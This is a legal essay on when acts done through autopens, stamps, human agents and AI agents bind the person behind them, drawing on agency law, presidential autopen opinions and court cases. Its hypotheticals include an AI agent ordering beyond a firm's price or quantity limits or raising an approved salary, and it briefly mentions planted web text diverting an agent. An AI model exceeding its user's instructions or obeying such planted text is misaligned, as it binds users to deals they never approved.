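# When an act done by a tool binds the person behind it: autopens, signature stamps, agency law and AI agents

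## What has to be shown before an act binds someone

People have long signed documents and made contracts through other people and through machines. A director lets a secretary stamp the company's cheques. A politician signs letters with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a real pen. A shop's software reorders stock overnight while the staff are asleep. Sometimes a person denies that such an act was theirs, and a court has to decide whether it binds them, which means whether they must accept its legal effects, such as having to pay a price, give up land or keep a promise.

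The same question now arises about AI agents, software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as buying, signing or writing, without the user approving each step. Few American statutes or judgments mention AI agents by name, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in a client alert, so lawyers reason from older rules about signatures, human representatives and software that places orders. Those rules developed separately and use some of the same words, most confusingly "agent", to mean different things.

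### Signatures, and contracts that need none

A signature identifies a person and shows that the person adopts a document. An autograph on a napkin identifies its writer as well as a signature on a lease does, but it doesn't show that the writer has adopted anything.

In September 2019 the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, confirmed that people may use electronic signatures even where a statute requires a signature. The signer must intend to authenticate the document, and the parties must meet any formalities that apply to that kind of document. The law firm Marriott Harrison reports that the Commission takes an intention to authenticate to mean an intention to be bound by the document.

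Judges cannot observe a signer's intention directly, so they infer it from outward evidence. According to *Law Commission report on the electronic execution of documents*, a summary by the law firm CMS, courts take an objective approach and consider all the surrounding circumstances. If a signer privately meant nothing by the signature, that carries little weight when all the visible evidence suggests otherwise. American commercial law is based on a similar idea, an intention to adopt or accept the document.

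The form of the mark matters rather little, because so much depends on intention. A summary of the 2019 report by Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives a range of forms, from a tick box on a website, through a name typed at the foot of an email, to secure software with a PIN or password. That breadth also explains how a machine-made signature can count as a person's own. But anyone at the keyboard can type a name at the foot of an email, so a typed name may be a valid kind of signature without being the signature of the person it names. According to the law firm Devonshires, the Commission's view is that either side may use an electronic signature as evidence to prove or disprove who signed and whether that person meant to authenticate the document.

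Most contracts don't need a signature. In English law a contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side (consideration) and an intention to create legal relations. People can meet these requirements aloud, in a short exchange of emails or by buying a coffee. Statutes require a signature for particular kinds of transaction, such as deeds and contracts to sell land. American states set their own exceptions in what lawyers call the statute of frauds, and these include many larger sales of goods.

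For deals not on the list, a signature is only useful evidence. If a person disowns an unsigned deal, the missing signature does not settle the dispute. The question is whether the offer or acceptance was theirs, as it usually is when software places an order.

### Principals, agents and instruments

A *principal* is the person or company for whom someone acts and whom the act may bind. A *legal agent* is a person who has agreed to act for a principal, under the principal's control, with power to change the principal's legal position. When a couple hire an estate agent to buy them a house, the couple are the principal. The estate agent is their legal agent if they have given the estate agent power to close the deal.

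That definition follows the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote its opening account of agency as a consensual relationship between two persons, usually with a third party on the other side of the deal. The third party matters a great deal here because it may not know what the other two have agreed. For example, a couple buying a house can settle with their estate agent who may do what without the seller being present.

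A *mere instrument* is a thing through which a person acts directly. When the director presses a rubber stamp onto a cheque, the director has signed the cheque. The stamp has made no agreement, has no duty of loyalty and has no powers to exceed.

An AI agent shares its name with the legal agent but, at least on its face, has the legal status of a stamp. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, say that software is not a legal entity, so it can neither enter an agreement on its own account nor answer for one. They add that the company behind the software might be the user's legal agent, a separate claim that is more awkward for the company. Desai and Riedl trace the confusion to two disciplines using the same word differently. Agents in computer science are "tools or instruments" that add to what people can do, whereas agency in law extends the legal personality of the principal.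 The classification is in dispute, since Desai and Riedl were writing against other scholars who want society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal sense, and an AI agent, unlike a stamp, can choose between suppliers.

*Attribution* is the legal finding that an act or record is the act of a particular person. If a supplier receives an order from a bakery's email account, attributing it to the bakery means finding that the bakery placed the order, rather than a thief with the password.

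*Authority* is a legal agent's power to bind the principal, and it comes in two main forms. Actual authority arises from what the principal told or showed the agent, as when a bar owner tells the manager to order the spirits each month. Apparent authority arises from what the principal led the other party to reasonably believe. Stern and Greenwood illustrate it with a bar manager who assures a distributor that she has authority to make agreements for the bar. That example is incomplete, because on Baker McKenzie's orthodox account the distributor's belief has to come from the *principal's* words or conduct, and the manager's own assurance is not enough. If the owner gave her the title of manager and paid for her last six orders without complaint, the distributor has grounds to believe she can order for the bar, even if the owner has privately told her to stop.

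Authority requires two persons, one acting for the other, whereas using an instrument involves only one. A court can therefore attribute an act to someone because they did it themselves with a tool, because a legal agent did it with authority, or because a statute makes the act theirs. The result is often the same, but the basis matters when something has gone wrong. For example, a manager can be said to have exceeded her authority, which would be an odd thing to say about a stamp.

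### What AI agents do for people in late 2026

People now delegate chores to AI agents such as Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta says Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists some of the chores people have given it: ordering groceries, cancelling forgotten subscriptions, returning goods, and getting through automated customer-service lines. One user reported that Muse had negotiated a lower internet bill.

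Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's AI assistant, Muse, in a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day (Meta, *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and the average purchase was over $200. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had more than 11 million users in the two countries by 9 November.

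OpenAI's rival product, Dots, works inside ChatGPT. It came out in September 2026 for individual subscribers who paid $100 a month, and on 2 December OpenAI opened it to those who pay $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a flat hunter who sets a budget and a list of must-haves and leaves the Dot to watch the listings. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy a Dot into a thread and leave it to find a meeting time.

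Meta and OpenAI both require the user to approve each purchase. Meta's Muse requires a separate approval even from a shopper who has already connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI built the same step into ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that Dots use in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or a face scan, and each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) describes this procedure and reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or periods.

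That change would matter more in law than shoppers might expect. Someone who has looked at a basket and put a finger on the sensor will struggle to deny that the purchase was theirs, but someone who only set a monthly limit in March has much more room to dispute an order in June. A check at the till also won't catch every contract, because a contract can be formed before anybody pays. If software that negotiates by email writes "agreed" to a supplier, the supplier may think it has a deal before any payment is made.

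Amazon has blocked the AI agent Muse from its site, and Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets. A seller that does accept orders from AI agents usually knows little about what the user told the software.

### Fifty chairs

A firm tells its AI agent to buy up to 50 chairs at no more than $200 each, which limits the whole purchase to $10,000.

The firm has set no other limits. It has not named a seller, a model, a delivery date or a returns policy, and it has not asked to see the order before the agent places it. This kind of approval is a standing instruction, which someone gives once as criteria or limits and which covers later acts. The instruction is between the firm and its software, and unless the firm also shows it to the seller, the seller sees only an order for chairs in the firm's name.

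### The order of the questions

A court could work through eight questions to decide whether an act done through a tool, such as an order for chairs, binds the person behind it. Few disputes need all of them. Taking them in order saves effort because an early answer can make a later question pointless. For example, if the law required the person to decide the matter personally, the court has little reason to study the wording of an instruction.

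1. *Is the mark the person's signature?* This matters only if the transaction needs a signature or someone relies on one. The mark may be a stamp, a typed name or the work of an autopen, and the court asks whether the person adopted it.

2. *Must the person decide or check personally?* Anyone at the firm may choose chairs. A lawyer who signs a court filing, on the other hand, vouches for having looked into what is in it. Where the law requires the decision or the checking from one particular person, the act is non-delegable, and even a very clear instruction to somebody else may not be enough.

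3. *Did the person approve this act, or only criteria?* A Muse user at the checkout approves one basket. The firm has approved a description, which a great many different orders would fit.

4. *Is the software a tool or an agent?* If it is a tool, the firm bought the chairs itself. If the law treats it like a legal agent, the rules on authority come in, with all their exceptions.

5. *Does a statute attribute the act?* Under the federal E-SIGN Act, which covers programs that act without human review at the time, a contract does not fail merely because such a program made it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person whom the contract would bind. Baker McKenzie points out that this wording leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

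6. *Was the act within the instructions?* An order for 50 chairs at $190 raises no difficulty on this score. An order for 60, or for 40 at $240, does, even though the second of those comes to $9,600. The court then has to look at what the firm led the seller to believe, and at whether the firm accepted the purchase afterwards. Lawyers call such later acceptance ratification.

7. *Was it an error or a theft?* The agent may have misread a price, or the seller may have mistyped it. An outsider may have stolen the firm's password, or planted text on a web page that diverted the agent from its task. Somebody bears the loss in each of these cases, and it need not be the same party every time.

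8. *What proof exists?* The firm may say $200 and the seller may say that nobody mentioned a limit. A dated copy of the instruction, a log of what the agent did and a record of any approval can decide a case that would otherwise come down to one party's word against the other's.

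## Whether a machine-made signature counts as the person's own

In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department whether the President could sign a bill without signing it by hand. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that a President who has decided to approve a bill may tell a subordinate to put the President's signature on it, for example with an autopen.

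The opinion is advice to one client, and courts need not follow it. To give that advice, the lawyers had to work out what it means to sign something, so they reviewed cases going back almost four hundred years about seals, stamps and people signing for others. Those cases are also the best guide to what happens when software signs for someone.

Under the Constitution, if the President approves a bill, "he shall sign it". Nobody in the drafting or ratification debates explained what "sign" meant. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore asked what lawyers of the 1780s understood by the word, on the theory that drafters who borrow a legal term also borrow its legal meaning. This method is less suited to "presented" and "return", which appear in the same section, because as far as the Office knew, they did not come from the common law, as it wrote in a later opinion (Office of Legal Counsel, 2011).

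### Signing by another person's hand

At common law a person could sign a document by having someone else write the person's name on it. Lawyers call this the principle of signatures.

Some trace the idea that a signature written by someone else can count as a person's own to Combe's Case (1614), which concerned people acting under a power of attorney. Chief Justice Coke reported the rule that an attorney must act in the name of the person who gave the power (the principal), not in the attorney's own. If agents had to write their principals' names on leases and deeds, the law had to treat those names as the principals' signatures. A Kentucky court said in 1830 that the principal is liable on such a contract "because, in law, the signature is his".

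Lord Lovelace's Case (1632) was about the officers of a royal forest, who sealed the rolls of their court. According to a passage in the case report, if one officer sealed the rolls with the others' assent, that one seal was as good as a separate seal from each. The passage seems to come from the Attorney General's argument, not the judges, as the Office of Legal Counsel admits in a footnote, but later courts cited it as the ruling.

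The Statute of Frauds of 1677 required a signed writing for certain contracts, including sales of land, and accepted the signature of the parties or of "their Agents thereunto lawfully authorized". A bill of exchange is a written order to pay money that the holder can pass on by signing it. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt ruled that a man could authorise someone else by word of mouth to endorse his name on such a bill, and that this was the same as if he had done it himself.

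American courts adopted the same rules. In a New York case of 1815, Merritt v. Clason, a broker wrote in a memorandum book that Isaac Clason had bought 10,000 bushels of rye at a dollar a bushel. Clason had written nothing himself, but the court held that he had signed, because he had expressly authorised the broker to make the contract and the broker had put Clason's name in the note of it. The authority did not have to be in writing. A Kentucky court observed in 1816 that requiring written authority would shut out everybody who could not write.

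### When the person had to be in the room

An agent could seal a deed, however, only with authority given in a sealed document. The courts made one exception, when the principal was present and told someone else to sign or seal. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote a leading treatise on agency, explained in 1839 that the law in that case treated the act as the principal's own, as if the principal had held the pen while somebody else guided the hand.

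Parliament had made a similar rule explicit for wills. Under the 1677 statute, another person could sign a will of land for its maker, but only "in his presence and by his expresse directions".

In Kime v. Brooks (1848), a North Carolina court explained why the person's presence matters. A woman had signed, sealed and delivered a deed for a man who was somewhere else. The court said this could not be his personal act, because he did not know firsthand that she was doing what he had told her to do. It "rested on his confidence" that she would follow his directions. A person who leaves an AI agent running overnight is in much the same position, because they too rely on confidence that it will follow their instructions.

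The old law therefore had two explanations of why a signature written by someone else was valid. If the principal watched it being written, it counted as the principal's personal act. If the principal was away, the signer acted under the principal's authority, which was enough for most contracts but had to be given under seal for a deed.

### How naming the document replaced watching it

In 1824 the law required the Secretary of the Treasury to sign Treasury warrants, but he was too ill to write. William Wirt, the Attorney General, advised that a stamp or copperplate would satisfy the requirement. He wrote that a signature made with a straw dipped in blood would be as valid as one in pen and ink. Stephen Mason's *The Signature in Law* reprints the passage from a later case.

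But Wirt required the Secretary to control the stamp. The Secretary had to keep possession of it and either apply it personally or have someone else apply it in the Secretary's presence and by the Secretary's authority. Wirt also assumed that the Secretary could still see well enough that nobody could pass off one paper for another. He conceded that a stamp is easier to forge than an autograph, and thought this might be a good reason for Congress to ban stamps, but Congress had not done so.

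A sick man at a desk can meet those conditions, but they are impractical for a government that issues bonds in bulk. In 1917 every federal farm loan bond had to carry a certificate signed by the Farm Loan Commissioner, and Acting Attorney General Davis had to decide whether the Bureau of Engraving and Printing could engrave the signature. Davis relied on Wirt's reasoning but dropped the requirement of presence. He concluded that the signature was valid if the Commissioner made it "his own conscious and deliberate act". To do that, the Commissioner had to direct the engraving, adopt the result as a signature and, before the bonds went out, be satisfied that the certificate was true. The direction had to identify the bonds "by number or other description".

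So the Commissioner had to identify the bonds by number, but no longer had to watch each one go through the press. The number served the same purpose for which Wirt had relied on the Secretary's watching.

Attorney General Gregory applied the same reasoning to the Navy in 1918. The chief of the Bureau of Navigation had to approve certain orders and vouchers, and authorised officers stamped and initialled them. Gregory accepted the stamps but warned that the chief could not delegate the duty of approving and had to have "in some appropriate way passed judgment" before anyone else applied the mark. Gregory's opinion is a slightly weaker precedent than Davis's because the rules required approval but did not mention a signature.

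Statutes required the President to sign many commissions, the documents that certify a person's appointment to office. In 1926 the Postmaster General asked whether postmasters' commissions could carry a printed facsimile of the President's signature instead. Alfred Wheat, a lawyer in the Solicitor General's office, said they could, provided that the Postmaster General first received the President's direction to issue the commission to a named person for a named office. "Whatever may be the mechanics of it," Wheat wrote, the record should show that the President had chosen that person. In 1929 he gave the same answer for notaries' commissions in the District of Columbia.

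By 1954 the government wanted to spare President Eisenhower from signing a commission for every United States marshal. J. Lee Rankin, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel, saw no objection to a mechanical signature. As a precaution, he recommended that the President sign a memorandum for the White House files naming everyone whose commission was to carry the facsimile. The President could then cover a whole group of commissions with one signature.

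Over those 130 years, the lawyers stopped requiring the officer to keep the stamp and be present when it was used, but they still required the officer to make the decision. In place of presence, they asked for a direction that identified the documents, which the Office of Legal Counsel calls "specific authorization".

### The mark and the decision

The 2005 opinion depends on distinguishing the decision to approve a bill from the physical act of putting a name on the paper, though the two usually happen together. The Office calls the physical act "ministerial", meaning that it leaves no room for judgement.

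The President cannot delegate the decision to approve a bill. Attorney General Cushing wrote in 1855 that approving a bill is a personal act, like a senator's vote, and the Office did not question this. If an aide signed the aide's own name to a bill, it would not become law. But a President who has read a bill and decided to approve it can have someone else affix the President's signature. In *Statement of John C. Harrison*, written for a Senate committee, Harrison (2025), a law professor who agrees with the opinion, divides an autopen signature into two steps. The President indicates that the signature is to go on a document, and someone then puts it there. If the President never took the first step, the document does not reflect the President's assent, even if the signature looks genuine.

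The Office argues mainly that the mark is separable in this way because the greater power includes the lesser. A merchant could authorise a broker both to choose the deal and to write the merchant's name, so surely the merchant could authorise the broker only to write the name. This is convincing for merchants but less so for a President, who lacks the greater power and so cannot derive the lesser one from it. The Office asserts that a President has the lesser power anyway, and gives other reasons for thinking so.

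The better argument comes from the words next to "sign" in the Constitution. Congress must "present" bills to the President, but for a century or so clerks have delivered most of them to other clerks. The President must "return" a vetoed bill, and a messenger carries it back. If "sign" alone required the President's own hand, a President on a trip could veto a bill by telephone but not approve one. It would be odd for the drafters to have wanted that.

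But every President up to 2005 had signed bills by hand, and the Office's lawyers had more than once told them to. William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice, wrote in 1969 that the President could delegate the act of signing "with the exception of signing bills". Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court Justice, wrote in 1975 that bills "may require" a personal signature. A 1984 memorandum by Ralph Tarr concluded that the President had to sign bills physically. On the Office's advice, officials flew one bill to China and another to Turkey for the President to sign.

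The Office replied that its predecessors had reasoned from the rule that nobody else can make the President's decision, and had paid little attention to whether somebody else can sign for him. It attributed the long practice to the limits of technology. Before email and fax, it said, a President who was away could not study a bill much sooner than the bill itself arrived. This explains the practice well for 1789 but less well for the twentieth century, when a short bill could have been sent by telegraph or read over the telephone.

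### The Patriot Act extension

President George W. Bush received this advice but did not use it. Emanuel (2015) quotes a former Bush White House aide who said that staff never signed a bill by autopen "in case a crazy judge ruled it was unconstitutional".

Barack Obama used an autopen to sign a bill on 26 May 2011, after Congress passed an extension of three Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire at midnight. Obama was at a summit in Deauville, France. According to Slate's *All the President's Signatures* (2011), staff woke him at 5:45 a.m. (11:45 p.m. in Washington), and he told an aide by telephone to use the autopen. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the White House press office announced at 11:53 p.m. that he had signed the act. According to CBS News' *Congressman questions Patriot Act "autopen" signature*, the White House said that Obama had reviewed and approved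 the bill before authorising the machine. If so, Obama made the decision and the aide only carried it out.

In *Letter to the Honorable Barack Obama, President of the United States*, Graves (2011) and 20 other members of Congress asked the President to sign the bill again in person and to stop using an autopen for legislation. They cited the older memoranda that had advised against it.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had already found the 2005 opinion persuasive in *What Does "Sign" Mean?*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. In his answer to the letter, he wrote that people ordinarily treat an act as belonging to whoever ordered it. He gave the example of Delilah, whom people remember as cutting Samson's hair, although in the Book of Judges she calls a man in to do it. He added that the members had quoted the dissenting memoranda without explaining why they were right, and that some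 of the memoranda were tentative or ambiguous.

Volokh also thought their remedy was useless. A bill that the President neither signs nor returns becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, unless Congress has adjourned. The extension was therefore law by 17 June, the date of the letter, whether or not the autopen signature was valid. If the signature was invalid, the old powers had lapsed for about twelve days, and a new signature in June could not change that.

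Turnipseed (2012), in *The President and the Autopen*, raised a more serious objection. Terry Turnipseed, a law professor at Syracuse University, objected to Obama being in France while the autopen signed for him, not to the use of a machine. He argued that English and American law had always required the principal and the proxy to be together when a proxy signed anything of high value. Slate's article makes the same argument for general readers and says the rule was meant to prevent fraud. It also counts 22 sources in the 2005 opinion that support a presence requirement, and treats their inclusion as a concession.

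The argument fails when stated that broadly. Ten thousand bushels of rye was a valuable cargo in 1815, yet the New York court required Clason's authorisation but not his presence. Holt did not mention presence, and neither did the clause on agents in the Statute of Frauds, which covered sales of land.

A narrower version is harder to answer. In the early cases where someone signed for an absent person, the law also let the absent person delegate the decision. Courts required the person to be present when the act had to be their own. The closest precedent the Office found for signing a bill was a 1908 Missouri case, in which the mayor of Kansas City approved an ordinance by having a secretary sign it in his presence, under a charter that closely followed the Constitution's wording. According to Blackstone, even the King of England had to sign by hand when he approved a bill while absent from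 Parliament. Government lawyers wrote the opinions that let an officer be elsewhere during the signing, and the earliest dates from 1917, so they are weak evidence of what "sign" meant in 1787.

The Office dealt with this in a footnote. It reasoned that presence was a way to control someone who had no other valid authority, and that a specific instruction to sign one identified bill gives the same control. This seems sensible, because a President who names the bill over the telephone runs little more risk of fraud than one who watches the pen move. The reasoning is less secure as history, and a court that cared mainly about the understanding of 1787 could reasonably disagree with the Office.

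Obama kept using the autopen when he was abroad. Blackman (2013) quotes a reporter's count of four bills signed this way, out of more than 700, by December 2013. Pardons raise a separate question, because the Constitution does not require the President to sign them.

### Mr Goodman's rubber stamp

In 1954, English judges disagreed about whether a solicitor had signed a letter by rubber-stamping it. The solicitor, Charles Goodman, had billed a company, J Eban Ltd, about £50 for his work. A statute required solicitors to sign either the bill or a letter sent with it. Goodman sent a typewritten letter and stamped it with a rubber stamp that reproduced his firm's name in his handwriting. The company refused to pay and argued, among other things, that he had not signed.

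Goodman won by two judges to one, but the majority were not happy about it. Sir Raymond Evershed, the Master of the Rolls, called the practice undesirable and said he would probably have decided the other way without the earlier cases. Lord Justice Romer gave the more practical reason that a client who doubted the stamp could telephone Goodman and ask.

Lord Justice Denning dissented, saying that a person must write his name with his own hand to sign. He said a typed name was not enough and a facsimile was worse, because it only made the letter look as though Goodman had signed it. Estates Gazette's *Do electronic signatures work?* quotes him as saying that the stamp is "the verisimilitude of his signature, but it is not his signature in fact". He added that people use "rubber stamp" contemptuously to mean "the thoughtless impress of an automaton", in contrast to the attention of a sensible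 person.

In *The Signature in Law*, Mason dismisses that remark as prejudice, noting that judges and bishops had used stamps for decades and that some people cannot write. English courts did not adopt the dissent's view of what a signature is. They have since accepted typed names and tick boxes, although the Court of Appeal gave Denning some support in a 1995 case. But he had a valid concern, because Parliament wanted solicitors to sign their bills so that a particular solicitor would take responsibility for the charges, and a stamp is no evidence that anyone has read the bill.

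Goodman had applied the stamp himself, so his case settled what a signature can look like but left open whether someone else can make it for the signer. The Court of Appeal considered that question a year later in *London County Council v Agricultural Food Products Ltd* (1955). The council's leases required its valuer to sign any notice to quit. An assistant valuer had written the valuer's name on two notices without adding "p.p.", the usual sign that one person is signing for another. The tenants noticed that the handwriting on the two notices did not match. Denning thought the omission was misleading and bad practice, but he accepted, based on Victorian cases, that the signature was valid so long as the valuer had authorised it. He said that valuers come and go, and that the valuer's personality "does not come into it".

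### What an AI agent adds

An autopen signs a finished text, and it writes the same name whatever the document says. An AI agent can do this too, but people mostly want it for the work that comes before the signature, such as finding a supplier, settling the terms, writing the order and deciding when to send it.

Drafting is the least troublesome of these. Presidents do not write the bills they sign. Under the 2005 opinion, the President need only consider a bill's contents and decide to approve them. If a landlord has an AI agent draft a lease, reads and approves it, and tells the software to apply a stored signature, the landlord has signed the lease. This case is simpler than that of an aide operating an autopen, because no second person carries out the decision. An Indiana court reasoned in this way in 1905, when a lawyer with an infected hand had the names on a petition typed under his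 supervision. The judge said that the typist was his agent "exactly as the keys and the types were".

The rule also covers batches of documents, if the person follows Rankin's advice. Suppose an employer approves a standard offer letter and a list of 80 recruits with a salary beside each name. Software can then sign all 80 letters, and each signature counts as the employer's own. But if one recruit asks for more money and the software raises the salary, the employer has not approved that letter, even though the recruit is on the list.

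The timing of a signature probably matters less than it seems to. Davis let the Bureau of Engraving and Printing add the Commissioner's signature "from time to time", so the Commissioner did not have to choose when each signature was added. A seller who approves a contract and tells an AI agent to sign it when the deposit arrives has still decided on that contract. An instruction to sign "when the price looks right" is different because it leaves part of the decision to the software.

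A machine-made signature is harder to treat as the person's own when the text can change after the person has approved it. Wirt worried about a clerk who slips the wrong paper in front of a sick man, and the modern equivalent is a revised draft under the same file name. *The Signature in Law* describes a 2006 Canadian case in which a medical expert gave evidence about a report that differed substantially from the one the lawyers had filed. The expert said that someone had put his signature stamp on the report without his authority, and the court did not let him testify. The stamp was genuine, but he had not adopted the text above it.

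An English case of 1890 is even closer to the case of an AI agent. A firm of solicitors had its name printed in bulk on blank court forms and filled in the details of each claim as it arose. The court rules required the solicitor to sign. Lord Esher thought the firm had done so, because it meant the printed name to be its signature and sent the forms out as its own. Lord Justice Fry disagreed, reasoning that a blank form that someone can fill in at any time does not guarantee that a solicitor has given the claim personal attention. Because the two judges were split, the lower court's ruling stood and the firm lost its costs.

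Under Esher's reasoning, a firm that lets an AI agent write orders above the firm's stored signature has signed every order, whereas under Fry's it has signed only a blank form. Fry was concerned with solicitors, whom the courts hold personally responsible for their papers, so his objection is weaker when the signer is buying furniture.

The firm has told its AI agent to buy up to 50 chairs at no more than $200 each. The agent finds a seller, writes a purchase order for 50 chairs at $190 each and puts the firm's name at the bottom. Nobody at the firm has seen the order. The rule for Presidents does not cover this, because the firm approved limits on price and quantity but not this document. But a firm buying chairs, unlike a President signing a bill, is free to let someone else decide. If a human buyer had signed the order for the firm, it would bind the firm under the wider form of the principle,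 which Holt applied in 1701.

The chef Gordon Ramsay lost a case on that wider principle in 2015. His father-in-law, Christopher Hutcheson, ran most of his business and had used a signature machine to put Ramsay's name to a personal guarantee of the lease of a London pub, at a rent of £640,000 a year. Ramsay said the signature was a forgery. But he knew that Hutcheson routinely used the machine on legal documents without asking him, according to JD Supra's *Ghost in the Machine*, and had earlier agreed that he was prepared to give personal guarantees. Mr Justice Morgan held that the guarantee bound Ramsay, even though Ramsay had not approved that document, because Hutcheson was his agent and had acted within his authority. If the machine had also chosen the pub and agreed the rent, the judge would have had no human agent whose authority he could examine.

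## Acts that a person must decide or check personally

The guarantee bound Gordon Ramsay although he had never approved it, because the law lets people delegate that kind of decision. But a lawyer may not leave the checking of a court filing to a clerk, and a doctor may not lend a colleague the password used to sign opioid prescriptions. In 1973, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland could not lawfully let a junior minister decide whom to detain without trial.

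These acts cannot be delegated, but the reasons differ. By signing, the lawyer vouches that he or she has checked something. The law gave the decision on detention to the holder of one office. A security rule ties the doctor's password to the doctor. The reason determines what goes wrong if software does the job instead. The lawyer's signature is valid, but the lawyer may be fined. The detention is unlawful, and the pharmacy receives a prescription it cannot fill.

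### When a signature vouches for a check

In 1991 Christ Clomon received six letters about a $9.42 debt to a seller of magazine subscriptions. Five carried the letterhead and facsimile signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time as general counsel for the collection agency, NCB Collection Services. Their text was in the first person, as if Jackson had considered the debt and was recommending what to do about it.

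Jackson had never seen Clomon's file or the letters. NCB wrote to about a million debtors a year for this one client. Its computer filled in form letters with names and balances from the client's tapes, printed and folded the letters, and sent the next one on a fixed schedule if the debtor did not answer. No employee looked at a debtor's file until the debtor replied. Jackson had only approved the wording of the forms and the procedure for sending them.

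A federal appeals court found in *Christ Clomon, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Philip D. Jackson, Defendant-appellant* (Cabranes, 1993) that the letters broke the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which forbids debt collectors to mislead people. Jackson had authorised the use of his signature and approved the standard text, which might seem to be enough under the principle of signatures, but the court asked how the least sophisticated consumer would understand the letters. A lawyer's signature on such a letter implies that the lawyer controlled or supervised the sending. Unless the letter contains wording to the contrary, it also implies that the lawyer formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case. Jackson had done neither. The court upheld an award of $1,000, the statutory maximum, although Clomon had not claimed any actual loss.

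Jackson would have misled the debtors just as badly if he had signed a million letters by hand without opening a file.

In many American states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a house files an affidavit, in which an employee swears from personal knowledge of the records to what the borrower owes. In 2010, employees of several large mortgage companies admitted that they had signed thousands of these affidavits a month without checking the figures. The press called this "robo-signing", although people did the signing. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

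So putting a human at the end of an automated process is not enough. An employee who approves one of an AI agent's affidavits every few seconds is doing what the robo-signers did, even if the drafts are better.

Lawyers make a similar promise to the federal courts. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. In Wadsworth v. Walmart, a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers in February 2025 over a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had taken the citations from his firm's AI tool without checking them, and had to pay $3,000. The other two had not used the tool, but their signatures were on the motion and they had not read it, so they had to pay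 $1,000 each.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has a rule with the same substance as Rule 11 and has issued guidance on how it applies to AI tools (USPTO 2024). Applicants may have software draft all or part of a document and generally do not need to disclose this. But whoever presents the document must have reviewed it, and "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry". If they don't review it, the office can strike the document, refer a lawyer for discipline or end the proceedings.

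Checking personally can use up much of the time that the software saves. For example, patent applicants give the examiner a list of earlier patents and publications relevant to their invention. An AI tool can find the items and fill in the form, but the person who signs it must first review every item and should remove the clearly irrelevant ones.

The lawyer who signs has to form a judgement about the particular debtor, but may work fast and leave the rest to other people or to automation. Cabranes contrasted Jackson with a lawyer in a Delaware case who had used a collection agency's information to decide independently whether to send each letter, and had not broken the law. In a later case before the same appeals court, which the law firm Orrick (2023) summarises, a debtor objected that non-lawyers had done some of the steps, that others were automated, and that the work could have taken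 very little time. The court held that none of this refuted the lawyer's statement that he had made a meaningful legal analysis of the account.

Cabranes accepted that mass mailing may be the only practical way to collect many small debts, but held that this did not excuse a misleading letter. NCB had sent Clomon's first letter in the name of an account supervisor, and it could have sent the other five cheaply without a lawyer's name on them.

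### When the law names the person who decides

British statutes give thousands of decisions to "the Secretary of State", who could not make them all personally. The Court of Appeal addressed this in Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), a dispute about the wartime requisition of a factory. Under the Carltona principle, responsible officials in a department normally exercise the minister's powers on the minister's authority. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the minister acts *through* the official, so the ordinary limits on delegation do not apply. The official's decision therefore counts as the minister's, just as a mark made with a person's authority can count as that person's signature.

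The case of Gerry Adams, later president of Sinn Féin, shows a limit to the principle. In July 1973 a junior minister made an order to detain him without trial. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted of both attempts in 1975. About thirty years later the government released a 1974 legal opinion suggesting that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally. Adams appealed, arguing that if his detention was unlawful, so were his convictions. The UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed and quashed them, according to its press summary of *R v Adams* (2020).

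The legislation treated the decision and the signature separately. Article 4(1) of a 1972 Order allowed the Secretary of State to make a detention order if it appeared to him that someone had been involved in terrorism. Article 4(2), quoted in FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), allowed a Secretary of State, a Minister of State or an Under Secretary to sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, saw no obvious reason to separate the two steps if a junior minister could take both. He thought the words "of the Secretary of State" showed that the order was personal to the Secretary of State.

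Lord Kerr also gave weight to the seriousness of the power, which allowed people to be detained without trial, possibly for an unlimited time. He inferred that Parliament wanted the Secretary of State to make such a decision personally. There was no evidence that this would have been an impossible burden. In an earlier case, Doody, the courts had let a junior minister decide, partly to spare the Home Secretary a great deal of work.

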